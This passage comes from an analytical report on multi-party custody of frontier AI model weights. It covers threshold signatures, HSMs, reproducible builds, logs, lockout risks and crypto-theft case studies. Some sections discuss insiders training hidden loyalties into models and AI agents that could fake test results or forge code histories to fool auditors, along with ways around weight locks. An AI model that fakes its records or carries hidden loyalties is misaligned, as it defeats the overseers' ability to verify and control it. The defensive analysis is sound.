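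Some changes bypass the signature threshold without altering it. In November 2026, a thief took $6.45 million from a cryptocurrency account that required several signatures. A blockchain analyst quoted in CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) thought the thief had used an add-on that let single keys or automated programs move funds without meeting the threshold. An auditor who checks only that the lab's threshold is still three of five would miss such a permission.

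### What new keys and deletion cannot undo

A lab that suspects a leak will want to re-key, but each kind of re-keying stops a different thief.

| What the lab replaces | Whom this stops | Who can still decrypt an old copy |
|---|---|---|
| The shares | A thief with one or two old shares | Anyone who kept the whole wrapping key |
| The wrapping key | A thief who has the old one but no wrapped data keys | Anyone who kept an old wrapped data key as well |
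| The data key, with the weights encrypted afresh | A thief who has the old data key but not yet the file | Anyone who kept the old file and its data key |

None of these changes stops someone who already has a readable copy of the weights from using it. Old backups are almost as serious a problem. A tape from before the change holds the old encrypted file and its wrapped data key, and an old HSM backup holds the old wrapping key. Anyone who restores both has the system as it was before the change, and the previous keyholders may be able to unlock it.

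Re-encrypting the weights is also slow if the lab has kept many checkpoints. At 2 gigabytes a second, one 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes. A single machine would need 25 days to re-encrypt the 2,160 checkpoints of a 90-day training run, and the lab would have to decrypt every one of them in the process.

Proof of deletion has a similar limit. An HSM can sign a statement that it has erased a key, and witnesses can watch a technician shred a disk. Both are good evidence about one device, but neither can show that nobody copied the contents beforehand.

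One test can show that a particular memory no longer holds the weights. The auditor sends the server enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for a fingerprint of that data combined with a fresh number. A server with room for 1.46 terabytes can't store 1.46 terabytes of random data and a model as well. But the auditor has to know how much memory the machine has, including its disks, and be sure that the server isn't getting the answer from another computer. The result covers only the machines that the auditor tested.

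Deletion evidence is therefore most useful when the weights have only ever been readable on approved machines, because the auditor then knows which machines to test. If engineers once copied checkpoints freely, no later ceremony can show that all the copies are gone.

### The Bybit theft

The exchange Bybit kept much of its ether in an account that released funds only after three people had signed. On 21 February 2025, thieves deceived the signers into giving three genuine signatures to replace the account's rules.

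The thieves prepared for about two and a half weeks. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* dates the start to 4 February, when a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside platform that Bybit's signers used, added files from a contaminated software project to a computer. The thieves then took over the developer's open sessions with Amazon's cloud service, which let them bypass the second login check. About two days before the theft, they altered a script that the Safe{Wallet} website sent to users' browsers. Investigators cited in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) found that the new code acted only on transactions from Bybit's account and one other, which probably belonged to the thieves, so the site worked normally for everyone else.

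On the day, Bybit was moving ether out of offline storage. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign, and no single person at the company could make such a transfer alone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered script did when one of them pressed "approve":

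1. It set the real request aside and sent a different one to the signer's hardware device.
2. When the signer approved on the device, it received a valid signature for the different request.
3. It put the real request back on display with the new signature attached, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.

Bybit's account consisted of two programs, one that held the funds and one that contained the rules, including the requirement for three signatures. The first program found the second by looking up a stored address. The substituted request overwrote that address without moving any money. From then on, the account took its rules from a program the thieves had written, so they no longer needed anyone's signature. They took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. Two minutes after the substituted request went through, they put the original script back on the website.

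CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Zhou, who signed last, said he didn't check the data on his device. It's not clear that checking would have alerted him. Rivas and colleagues compared the two requests as a signer's software would display them, and both consisted largely of strings that a person can't interpret. One field differed, and it showed that the request would run outside code with control over the account. But Bybit had approved a legitimate request of the same type five weeks earlier.

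Half an hour after signing, Zhou learned from his finance chief that the ether was gone. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit survived on loans, including 40,000 ether from a rival exchange that asked for no collateral.

### Approving a number that nobody can read

The example lab's independent director could easily end up in Zhou's position. Suppose an engineer asks the keyholders to approve a new version of the serving program that fixes a fault. The director receives a measurement, the fingerprint an attested server uses to prove what it has loaded. It is a string of 64 or more letters and digits, and the director can't tell by looking at it whether the program is safe or leaks the weights.

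The request could be bad in three ways. The source code may contain a hidden way to export weights. The source code may be clean, but the program may have been built from different code. Or both may be fine, but the director's screen may show one measurement while the signing card signs another, similar to what happened at Bybit.

A director can't settle any of this by looking at the measurement string, but can insist on receiving it by two routes, for example from the lab and from an outside team that independently built the program, and can compare both copies with the string on the card reader's own display. The director should also get a short signed statement from a reviewer on what the new version does differently. The director refuses if the strings differ or if nobody will sign the statement.

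Better design would make the comparison easier. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's account could do far more than the company needed. An account that allowed only simple transfers could have shown its signers readable requests, and would have had no command for running outside code. The lab could likewise limit its key system to a few types of request, each with its own fixed wording, such as "add this serving program" or "replace this keyholder", and a request to change the rules should never look like a request to unlock a checkpoint. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a separate service that checks every signed request against preset limits. At the lab, this service could reject any rule change that arrived through the ordinary route.

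### Higher thresholds and longer delays

At its first key ceremony, the lab required approval from three of five keyholders to unwrap data keys, change users, or install firmware. Requiring four approvals to change users or install firmware would be safer. Three keyholders who can change the membership can replace the two who disagree and keep control permanently.

A chief executive who controls the head of security and the independent director has a 14 percent chance of reaching three approvals, if each of the others has a 5 percent chance of giving in. Reaching four requires two of the remaining three:

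3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent

Lowering the higher threshold must also require four keyholders. If three can lower it from four to three, it adds a step but no security. The higher threshold also lets any two keyholders block a change, including one the lab badly needs. And it doesn't stop an HSM maker who can sign new firmware, or an administrator who can reset the device, unless the device requires the keyholders' cards for both actions.

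It is harder to decide how many signatures a new serving program should need. New programs arrive every few weeks, so the lab will want to approve them with three. But a program that stops sending records to the auditor changes the terms of custody, just as a new keyholder does. The lab could write down what every serving program must do, let three keyholders approve versions that comply, and require four for any exception, though someone would still have to judge whether a version complies.

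A delay before a change to the lock takes effect gives the other keyholders time to object. The Drift theft also involved such a change. Drift's system could have enforced a delay, but Four Pillars reports that it was set to zero seconds.

With a 72-hour delay, every keyholder at the lab, including those whose approval wasn't needed, would get a notice as soon as anyone proposed a change. The notice has to come from software that decodes the signed request itself, or it will repeat any false description that fooled the signers. Anyone who wants to shorten the delay should have to wait out the existing one first.

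Delays don't help if an attacker can use the ordinary route. The Liquid Network, a system in which companies jointly guard bitcoin, has an emergency procedure that requires two of three backup keys and a wait of about 56 days. In September 2026 somebody withdrew around 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, without using that procedure. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* describes an ordinary withdrawal request that was validly signed with 11 of the 15 keys, although the tokens exchanged for the bitcoin should never have existed. The service that processed the withdrawal blamed a bug in Liquid's software. If so, eleven signatures gave little more protection than one, because the signers all relied on the same faulty check.

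The example lab would face the same danger if each keyholder ran a key broker to check the servers' attestations. If the lab's engineers write the code for all five brokers and send out the updates, they can change all five at once, even though five different organisations run them. Keyholders should install updates only after an outside check, and preferably at different times from one another.

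Urgent repairs need a faster rule for tightening the policy than for loosening it. When researchers publish an attack on a processor, any two keyholders could be allowed to remove that processor from the approved list immediately, while adding hardware or software would still require the full number of approvals and the full delay. Fast removal can't release a key to anything new, but it can cause an outage. An attacker might also use it to remove the safe version of a program so that the lab rushes to approve a bad replacement.

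### Reproducible builds

A build process turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a machine can run. Two builds of the same source usually differ slightly because the process inserts things like the time and folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement.

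At the lab, the engineers would give the source code to the auditor and a second outside team. Each would build the program on its own machines and compute the measurement. If both results match the one the lab wants approved, the keyholders know the program came from the code the reviewers read. To slip something in during the build without being detected, an engineer would have to do it on all three sets of machines.

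The Bybit case shows why the last step, in which the server proves what it loaded, matters. After the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) announced that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe{Wallet}'s source code. The source could be clean because the thieves had changed the copy on the website. Rivas and colleagues think pinning, where a browser accepts a script only if it has the expected fingerprint, would have stopped the thieves unless they could also alter the page that listed the fingerprint. The release policy is the lab's equivalent of that page, so the power to edit it needs strong protection.

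Rebuilding does not catch every problem. Three teams that use the same corrupted build tool will produce the same corrupted program, so at least one of them should use tools from a different source. Identical files also do not show that the code is safe. A flaw that lets weights out may look like an ordinary mistake, and if reviewers miss it, the three measurements will still match.

### Public logs

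Rebuilding protects the keyholders who take part in a decision, while an append-only log helps everybody else find out that the decision took place. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so deleting or editing an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows. A keyholder who wrote down last month's final fingerprint can tell whether somebody has since changed last month's entries. Many logs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 fingerprints.

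The lab could publish every change to its keyholders, thresholds, firmware and release policy in such a log, and build its brokers to ignore any change that isn't logged. The chief executive could then no longer make an exception in secret. To protect trade secrets, the public version could contain only fingerprints, and the keyholders would get the details.

The operator of the log might show the auditor one version and the public body another, so the keyholders need to compare their latest fingerprints directly. Someone also has to watch the log. Bybit's account was on Ethereum, which is itself a public log. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the security researcher known as samczsun recalls that observers took only minutes to see that the account had switched from publicly verified code to a new, unverified program, but by then more than a billion dollars had left the account.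 If changes were logged and then delayed, watchers would have a chance to act before they took effect.

### Fingerprints of the weights

An attacker might change the model that the serving program loads instead of the program itself. Banerjee writes in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that each model's name probably points to a folder in the company's cloud storage. Anyone who can replace the files in that folder can give every user a different model under the same name. Banerjee recommends integrity checks, storage that keeps earlier versions, and regular audits of the folders.

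The lab can check the model's integrity with the fingerprint that Forethought recommends taking right after training. The fingerprint is typically 32 bytes long, and each keyholder keeps a copy. The serving program computes it again whenever it loads the model, and stops if the result differs from the original. A processor that handles 2 gigabytes a second would need 17 minutes to fingerprint the lab's 2 terabytes, which is too long for a restart. If the lab divides the file into 64 pieces and fingerprints them in parallel, the check takes about 16 seconds.

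Keeping the fingerprint in several places matters because an insider who can alter the weights can probably alter a fingerprint stored next to them. But every legitimate change to the weights, even compressing them from two bytes each to one, produces a new fingerprint. So the lab needs a rule for registering new fingerprints, and whoever controls the register can list a tampered model's fingerprint as official.

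Banerjee guesses that an insider's easiest route would be to train a hidden loyalty into a model and persuade colleagues to adopt it, perhaps by giving it some impressive new ability. Secretly swapping files carries a high risk of discovery, whereas the fingerprint of an officially adopted model would match perfectly. He therefore wants several independent teams to review and sign off each new main model, with a permanent record and periodic outside audits. At the example lab, one team could train the model, another test it and a third put it into service. This would be a real obstacle for a rogue researcher, but a much smaller one for the chief executive, who is in charge of all three teams.

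### When agents run the infrastructure

Separate teams protect a lab because each contains people who might refuse an order or ask an awkward question. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are taking over much of these teams' work. Banerjee and Aarne cite large technology companies reporting that AI writes 25 to 30 percent of their new code, but those figures are already old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

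Suppose six people are needed today to write, review, test, build, install and monitor a change to the serving program, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting an improper request. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. If agents do all the work on one administrator's instructions, that chance falls to 10 percent, unless the agents themselves refuse.

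AI agents might refuse to quietly widen a release policy. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone circumvent security or insert secret loyalties. It also describes how this could fail if managers argue that stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity, and the company then replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Such a system might widen the policy, since doing so may well be legal. The leaders whom the refusals are meant to restrain also decide how the company trains its agents, and may have access to versions that refuse nothing.

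Agents also give thieves a new way in. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) calls a record heist. According to the exchange's first report, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hackers infected one employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. They then used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' machines. On one they found a permission to deploy software, and nine days later they used it to run the program that launched the theft. The report doesn't suggest that the AI tool acted on its own, but anyone who hijacks a tool that can reach many engineers' machines gains all those engineers' access.

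The example lab can let agents write and test changes to its serving program without giving the agents access to the second lock. No agent should hold a keyholder's card, administer an HSM or edit the release policy, and the records of what agents do should go straight to the auditor. Banerjee expects an AI capable of planting hidden loyalties in its successors could also fake test results and forge the history of code changes, so the auditor could put little trust in records the agents keep.

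Agents could help the keyholders as well. An auditor who can't afford to have people read every new version could have agents rebuild each one within hours of receiving it and check for ways it could export weights. The auditor should use a model from a different company, because if the lab's own model both writes and reviews the serving program, one hidden loyalty could corrupt both the program and the review.

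## Lockout, holdouts and deadlock

Controls that keep thieves from accessing the weights can also shut out the lab. A lockout occurs when too few keyholders are able to approve access, perhaps because they have lost their cards or don't answer the phone. A holdout is a keyholder who is able to approve access but refuses in order to gain something. A deadlock occurs when the keyholders persistently fail to agree. Most remedies make the weights easier to access, which can also help a thief or the chief executive.

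### The price of a high threshold

Suppose each keyholder is unavailable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Under a three-of-five rule, unlocking fails if three or more are unavailable at once. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9 percent

The table compares this risk with the risk of theft, again assuming that each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised.

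| Rule | Unlocking fails | Thieves reach a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| Three of three | 27% | 0.013% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | 41% | 0.00003% |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 0.0033% |

A five-of-nine scheme is almost as hard for thieves to defeat as a four-of-five scheme, and it fails to reach its threshold about 90 times less often. A lab that wants more security should therefore add keyholders as it raises the threshold, if it can find nine people who are really independent.

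Keyholders also tend to be away at the same time. If each is unavailable 40 percent of the time in the last week of December, the three-of-five rule fails 32 percent of the time.

Unlike a keyholder's absence, the loss of a share is permanent, so losses accumulate until the lab replaces the missing shares. If each keyholder has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a share and nobody checks for five years, the lab has about a 0.76 percent chance of losing three or more shares and being locked out permanently. Checking every year and replacing any missing shares reduces the five-year risk to about 0.04 percent.

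### The cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) locked itself out of its election in 2025. It used Helios, a voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three were needed to decrypt the result. According to the IACR's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, this requirement prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or decide the outcome.

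After spending a month on an election for seven positions, the association could not count any votes because one of its three trustees had irretrievably lost their private key. The other two had supplied their shares, but all three were needed. According to DIGIT, the association voided the election, replaced the trustee, lowered the threshold to two of three and gave trustees written procedures. It immediately started a new election.

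heise online's *WTF* describes the new threshold as a slight weakening of security, because two trustees can now collude. On the assumptions in the table, the change cuts the risk of failure from 27 to 2.8 percent and makes a successful theft about 58 times as likely. The written procedures may matter as much. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had already warned that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

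The association's members could vote again, but a lab that lost the key to its only copy of a model would have to repeat the training run. The new run would not recreate a disputed checkpoint that an auditor needed as evidence.

### The safe that would not open

In February 2020 a broken lock delayed the ceremony for signing with the internet's DNS root key. On 11 February, the day before it was scheduled, staff in El Segundo tried to replace the locks on two safes because the manufacturer no longer supported them. The second safe wouldn't open. Davies (2020) recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move. The mechanism was tricky, so staff had to consider whether the person dialling had made a mistake.

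A locksmith expected to drill through the lock in a few hours, but it took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's defences against burglars. The ceremony needed three crypto officers, and most had planned to stay only two days. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, three could stay longer. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February.

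As IANA had promised in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the delay did not interrupt the service, because the ceremony was producing signatures for April to June. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia. The example lab would have much less time to resolve a delay if its servers had to renew their permission every 24 hours.

IANA revised its maintenance procedures to make them more transparent. It needed its emergency plans again almost immediately, because the pandemic stopped the officers travelling to the April ceremony. Its buildings had been designed to allow a ceremony run entirely by staff, but Davies acknowledges that nobody had properly defined when staff could use that option. He also notes that recovery was much harder because the roles were spread around the world, which makes collusion harder.

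The Register (2020) reports that IANA considered drilling open the officers' deposit boxes. Instead, four of the seven officers sent their credentials to employees in Los Angeles, who stood in for them at the key-signing ceremony. The officers watched on a private video call and could interrupt. ICANN's board had approved the plan a week earlier (*Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*, 2020). Staff signed nine months of key material instead of three, so they wouldn't need another ceremony until February 2021.

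When IANA consulted the community, Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without the officers present would destroy confidence in the custody model. He had a point, because for that ceremony the operator's employees held everything they needed to use the key, and the outsiders could only watch and object. IANA reduced the risk by announcing the plan, getting the officers' consent and broadcasting the ceremony.

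### The Parity wallets

In November 2017, the owners of 587 cryptocurrency wallets lost access to their money even though they still had their keys. The wallets, made by Parity Technologies, required several signatures. Like Bybit's account, each wallet held funds but relied on a separate program for its rules, and all 587 used the same program.

Parity had never initialised the shared program, a step that would have stopped strangers from claiming it. On 6 November a user called devops199 made himself its owner and then deleted it, apparently by accident. Because the program checked the signatures, no combination of them could then release the money. Parity's own review, quoted by Sophos, put the amount blocked at 513,774.16 ether, which Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech Has No Intention of Splitting Ethereum Over 513000 Stranded ETH* valued at around $150 million.

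In August, a user had recommended initialising the program, according to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*. Parity treated this as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update. After the freeze, Parity stopped offering new wallets of this kind and commissioned an outside audit, Finance Magnates reported.

A cryptocurrency researcher told Fortune (2017) that only a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules, could restore the program. A Parity employee, Afri Schoedon, proposed one in *EIP-999*, which would have restored the program in a version that nobody could claim or delete. Some users worried about setting a precedent. Parity said it wouldn't split the network to recover the funds, and they stayed frozen.

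The example lab could be locked out in the same way if it lost both HSMs and the encrypted backup, even if all five keyholders still had their cards. So besides checking the cards each year, the keyholders need to restore the backup on a spare device and decrypt a real checkpoint.

### When a keyholder refuses

Custody would be pointless if keyholders could not refuse requests, but a keyholder may use a refusal to bargain for something unrelated to the model's safety. The auditor might hold out for a larger contract, the trustee for another board seat, or the public body for a policy concession. The head of security could refuse to open a checkpoint that would embarrass the chief executive.

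A holdout's bargaining power depends on whether the lab can do without that person. Under a three-of-five scheme, the auditor's approval is decisive only if exactly two of the other four are available and willing to approve. If each is available and willing 90 percent of the time, this happens about 4.9 percent of the time. The auditor is decisive 29 percent of the time under four of five, and 66 percent under five of five. If a week's delay would cost the lab $20 million, a decisive auditor could demand almost that much. If the lab could get the approval it needs from either the auditor or the trustee, each would have a reason to ask for less than the other.

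A holdout is hard to distinguish from a keyholder with a real concern. The lab can require a written reason for each refusal and forbid keyholders from accepting anything in exchange for approval. These rules expose crude demands, but a clever holdout will describe a commercial demand as a safety concern.

### Parties who would rather not contribute

Game theorists have studied a related problem, in which people who hold shares of a secret may prefer not to reveal them. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) assumes that each person's first priority is to learn the secret and their second is for as few others as possible to learn it. Everyone is supposed to reveal their shares at the same time.

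Suppose the example lab's director is deciding whether to reveal a share under three of five:

- If fewer than two others reveal theirs, nobody learns the secret whatever the director does.
- If exactly two others do, the director can combine their shares with the unrevealed one and learn the secret. Withholding stops the others from learning it.
- If three or more others do, everybody learns it anyway.

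The director never loses by withholding a share and sometimes gains. All five keyholders can reason this way, so nobody reveals one. Using several rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which is the last, because nobody will reveal a share in that round, so nobody has a reason to reveal one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Halpern and Teague's solution is to make the final round unpredictable. In a simple version, three people need all their shares to recover the secret. Each tosses a coin in secret and is supposed to reveal a share only on heads. They then show their coins. If somebody got heads but withheld their share, the others stop for good. Otherwise, they get new shares and try again until all three toss heads and reveal their shares.

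With fair coins, a cheat who got heads has a one-in-four chance that both others also got heads and revealed their shares. Otherwise, the cheat learns nothing and the game ends. If the cheat values everyone learning the secret at 1, nobody learning it at 0 and learning it alone at 3, cheating is worth 0.75 on average, which is less than the 1 from everyone learning it. If learning it alone is worth 5, cheating is worth 1.25, and the group has to make heads less likely.

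In this version, if exactly two people get heads, the third sees both their shares and learns the secret alone. The full protocol avoids this by having the three work out jointly whether the number of heads is odd, without showing their coins, and reveal shares only when it is. If the chance of heads is one in four, a cheat now succeeds one time in ten, but honest players need 64 rounds on average.

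Halpern and Teague also claimed that two people could never solve the problem. *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) showed that they could if the dealer hands out shares of an obviously false secret in some rounds. Neither person knows in advance whether a round is real, so anyone who withholds a share risks ending the game before the real secret comes up. Both methods need everyone to reveal their shares at the same moment, since otherwise everyone would wait for the others. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache) later removed that requirement. *Games For Exchanging Information* argues that some earlier protocols still fail when people reason backwards from the end.

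Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, make the more basic criticism that Halpern and Teague's assumptions suit a secret like a treasure map, which is worth more when fewer people have read it. But people often want a key to be used without wanting to know it, and everyone benefits from its use whether or not they helped. A keyholder then weighs the benefit of unlocking against the drawbacks of taking part, such as lost time or responsibility for the result.

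Desmedt and Slinko's model has two kinds of stable outcome when three of five keyholders must approve. In one, exactly three approve, each of whom gains more than they lose by taking part, and the other two do nothing. In the other, nobody approves, because a single approval would achieve nothing. They add that failing to unlock may be the better outcome if the keyholders think unlocking would be harmful.

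This second model fits most of the example lab's decisions, because the lab's keyholders approve with HSM cards or use threshold decryption, and neither method gives them the key. The main danger in this model is that all five keyholders ignore a late-night request because each expects the others to answer. A rota that names three people on duty would help. Halpern and Teague's problem arises if the lab instead gives keyholders plain Shamir shares and fragments of the encrypted file. A rival company that holds one share could then collect two others, withhold its own and be the only keyholder able to recover the data key.

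### Remedies and what they give away

| Remedy | What it helps with | What the chief executive could gain | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare share | Lost shares | Another vote, if the company stores it | One more share to steal |
| Deputies | Holidays and illness | Influence over whoever appoints them | More people to bribe or hack |
| Time limit | Endless delay | A chance to send requests when keyholders are away | A deadline that discourages checking |
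| Default outcome | Silence | Automatic approval, if silence means yes | A reason to block keyholders' phones |
| Arbitration | Holdouts and deadlock | A friendly arbitrator, if the lab chooses one | Little, unless the arbitrator holds a share |
| Break-glass procedure | Emergencies | An excuse for skipping the usual checks | The same excuse, if the thief can cause an emergency |

If the lab added a sixth share and kept it in a bank vault, any three of six shares would unlock the weights, instead of any three of five. If the lab could retrieve the sixth share as reliably as the others, the chance that unlocking fails would fall from 0.9 to 0.13 percent. The chance of theft would rise from 0.12 to 0.22 percent, assuming the vault is no safer than a keyholder.

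Appointing deputies weakens security more. If every keyholder has a deputy who is authorised to act at any time, and their absences are independent, unlocking fails about once in 100,000 attempts. But a thief can approach either person in each pair, so the risk of theft rises to 0.8 percent. The lab could limit this risk by activating a deputy's card only during a recorded absence and telling all the other keyholders when it does. Each keyholder's own organisation should choose the deputy, because otherwise the chief executive could fill the posts with allies.

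A deadline is only useful if the agreement specifies what happens when it passes. For most requests, a keyholder's failure to answer should count as a refusal. Otherwise, the chief executive could request a copy of the weights during a holiday and get it because nobody answered in time. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, a vendor's white paper, suggests taking deposits from participants and keeping those of anyone who doesn't contribute. The example lab could fine keyholders who fail to answer, but it should not fine those who refuse.

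An arbitrator can decide whether a refusal was made in good faith but can't create a missing share. If the arbitrator holds a spare share, the lab has in effect appointed a sixth keyholder. The lab could instead let the arbitrator order a replacement, but at least four keyholders would still have to register the new card. If two refused, the deadlock would continue. The lab may have to accept that risk, because an arbitrator who could overrule everyone would be a single point of control.

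A break-glass procedure allows people to skip some normal checks in an emergency and account for it later. The root key operator's experience in 2020 suggests deciding in advance what triggers the procedure. Later review works well for actions the lab can undo but badly for copying weights out, which is irreversible.

### Starting, stopping, moving and deleting

Since mistakes differ in how easily the lab can reverse them, a single threshold for everything makes little sense. The example lab might use these rules:

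| Action | Approvals needed | Delay | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an approved program | None, because the release policy covers it | None | It restarts |
| Start a new program | Three | 72 hours | It stays off |
| Pause the service for up to a day | One | None | It keeps running |
| Stop it for longer | Two | None | It resumes after the pause |
| Move weights to a new site | Four | 72 hours | They stay where they are |
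| Delete a model permanently | Four | 30 days | The lab keeps it |

A single keyholder can pause the model for one day, because a pause only interrupts service. Repeating the pause requires a second approval, since otherwise any keyholder could keep the model stopped until the others gave in. Moving or deleting the weights requires four of the five keyholders, because nobody can undo the theft of a copy or the destruction of a key. This higher threshold makes it more likely that an action will lack enough approvals, but these actions are seldom urgent. If intruders break into a data centre, staff can wipe its machines' memory as part of an ordinary stop, without four approvals, because encrypted copies of the weights remain elsewhere.

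Ordinary secret sharing can't enforce this table, because any three keyholders who could reconstruct the wrapping key could use it for anything. The lab has to either program the HSM to require different quorums for different commands or use a separate key for transfers between sites, split so that reconstructing it takes four of the five shares.

### A security patch at night

At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, an engineer at the example lab discovers that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the serving program. A crafted request makes the program return small pieces of its memory, which contains the weights. The fix is a few lines long, but it changes the program's measurement, so the keyholders have to approve it.

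Suppose there is no on-call rota and each of five keyholders independently has an even chance of answering the phone within half an hour. The chance of reaching at least one is 97 percent, at least two 81 percent, at least three 50 percent, and at least four 19 percent. The lab should therefore stop the leak first, because that needs the fewest people, and repair the program afterwards.

1. At 2:15 the engineer shuts down the affected servers. They restart with an older approved program that has fewer features and lacks the flaw.
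2. At 2:40 the two keyholders who have answered, the head of security and the auditor, remove the faulty program from the release policy.
3. By 4:45 the auditor and a second outside team have each rebuilt the repaired program. Their measurements match the lab's, and a reviewer confirms that nothing else has changed.
4. At 5:20 the trustee joins the other two in approving it under the break-glass procedure, which waives the 72-hour delay. At least two of the three approvals must come from outside the company.
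5. All five keyholders receive a notice. Any two can cancel the approval, which expires after 72 hours unless three keyholders renew it.
6. On Monday the director and the public body, who didn't approve the patch, lead a review of the whole incident.

Customers get poorer service for about three hours. If the lab had no safe older program, they would get no service, but that would still do less harm than leaking the model.

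The chief executive could invent an emergency like this one to get a harmful program approved. The 72-hour limit would give little protection, because the weights can be copied out over a fast connection in less than half an hour. The lab therefore keeps the outside rebuilds and the limits on outgoing data even during an emergency. The keyholders should investigate if engineers invoke the procedure every month.

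### Too many requests

Keyholders who see the same harmless request every day will probably read it less carefully, as Anthropic suspected happened with staff who reviewed its coding agent's commands. The quorum's error rate can then rise faster than each keyholder's. If each of five keyholders misses a bad request 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.9 percent. If fatigue raises each person's error rate to 50 percent, that chance rises to 50 percent. These rates are illustrative and assume independent mistakes. That assumption fails if a keyholder approves because two colleagues already have, in which case the third signature adds no further check.

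An attacker can also resubmit a refused request. If a bad request has a 0.9 percent chance of approval each time and nobody remembers the earlier refusals, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 58 percent. The approval system should show every keyholder the previous refusals and hide colleagues' current votes until that keyholder has voted.

The most effective remedy is to send keyholders fewer requests, which is another reason to let a release policy handle server restarts.

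## Retraining, distillation and other ways round the lock

If the chief executive of the example lab asks to unlock its newest model and three of the five keyholders refuse, the file stays encrypted, but the chief executive still controls the company's training data, code, staff and computers. How much the refusal limits the chief executive depends on whether he or she can use the model where it already runs, fall back on an earlier version, train a replacement, or train another model to imitate the original.

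### Using the model where it is

The lab runs about 5,000 copies of the model for its customers. A chief executive who may lawfully use that service could assign 500 of them to work around the clock on a private project. The keyholders would not be asked to approve this, because the servers would still be running a program they had already approved. Custody of the file therefore does not prevent exclusive use.

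The approved program's safety filters and logs might still hinder a plotter. But Forethought notes that some of the help a plotter would want is hard to tell from legal activities such as lobbying, and that the pattern may emerge only over many sessions. An auditor who read the requests one at a time would probably see only an executive asking for political advice. Forethought recommends reviewing the logs afterwards, alongside information about each user's role and duties.

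A model is more dangerous in a leader's hands if it has no guardrails, meaning that it doesn't refuse requests and has no filters around it. Labs have legitimate uses for these models, such as measuring how much a model could help a criminal. Forethought suggests letting staff reach them only through an interface that records and monitors use, or requiring permission from several people. It adds that a lab could avoid training them.

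Unlike file custody, multi-party permission lets keyholders approve or refuse a particular use by particular people. At the example lab, a request for the unguarded model would state the purpose, the users, the number of copies and an end date. Three keyholders might approve 20 copies for a week of testing, after which their key brokers would stop renewing the servers' permission. Without the cap on copies, an approval for a small safety test could cover a project of any size.

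The weak point is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks rules the original follows, and researchers do it all the time. Forethought calls for more research on this problem. If the lab required permission only for models it had labelled "unguarded", the requirement wouldn't cover a new one that nobody had labelled yet. The lab could treat every new variant as unguarded until somebody had tested it, but this would slow down a lot of harmless research.

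Forethought also proposes giving trusted outsiders, such as auditors, regulators and legislators from several parties, the same access as executives to the model's strategic and other general abilities. Where that is too risky, the outsiders should at least be able to monitor how others use the model. Sharing access addresses exclusive use more directly than a lock does, since people who might resist a leader get the same help as the leader. It also gives thieves more accounts to hijack, so the lab would have to decide separately whether to share each dangerous ability.

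### Earlier checkpoints and variants

The cheapest substitute for a locked model is a similar one the lab already has, such as a checkpoint saved during training. Suppose the original run took 90 days and cost $1 billion, spread evenly. Finishing the run again from the day-60 checkpoint would cost about $333 million, and from the day-80 checkpoint about $111 million. If the lab saved checkpoints hourly, finishing from the last one before the end would cost about $460,000.

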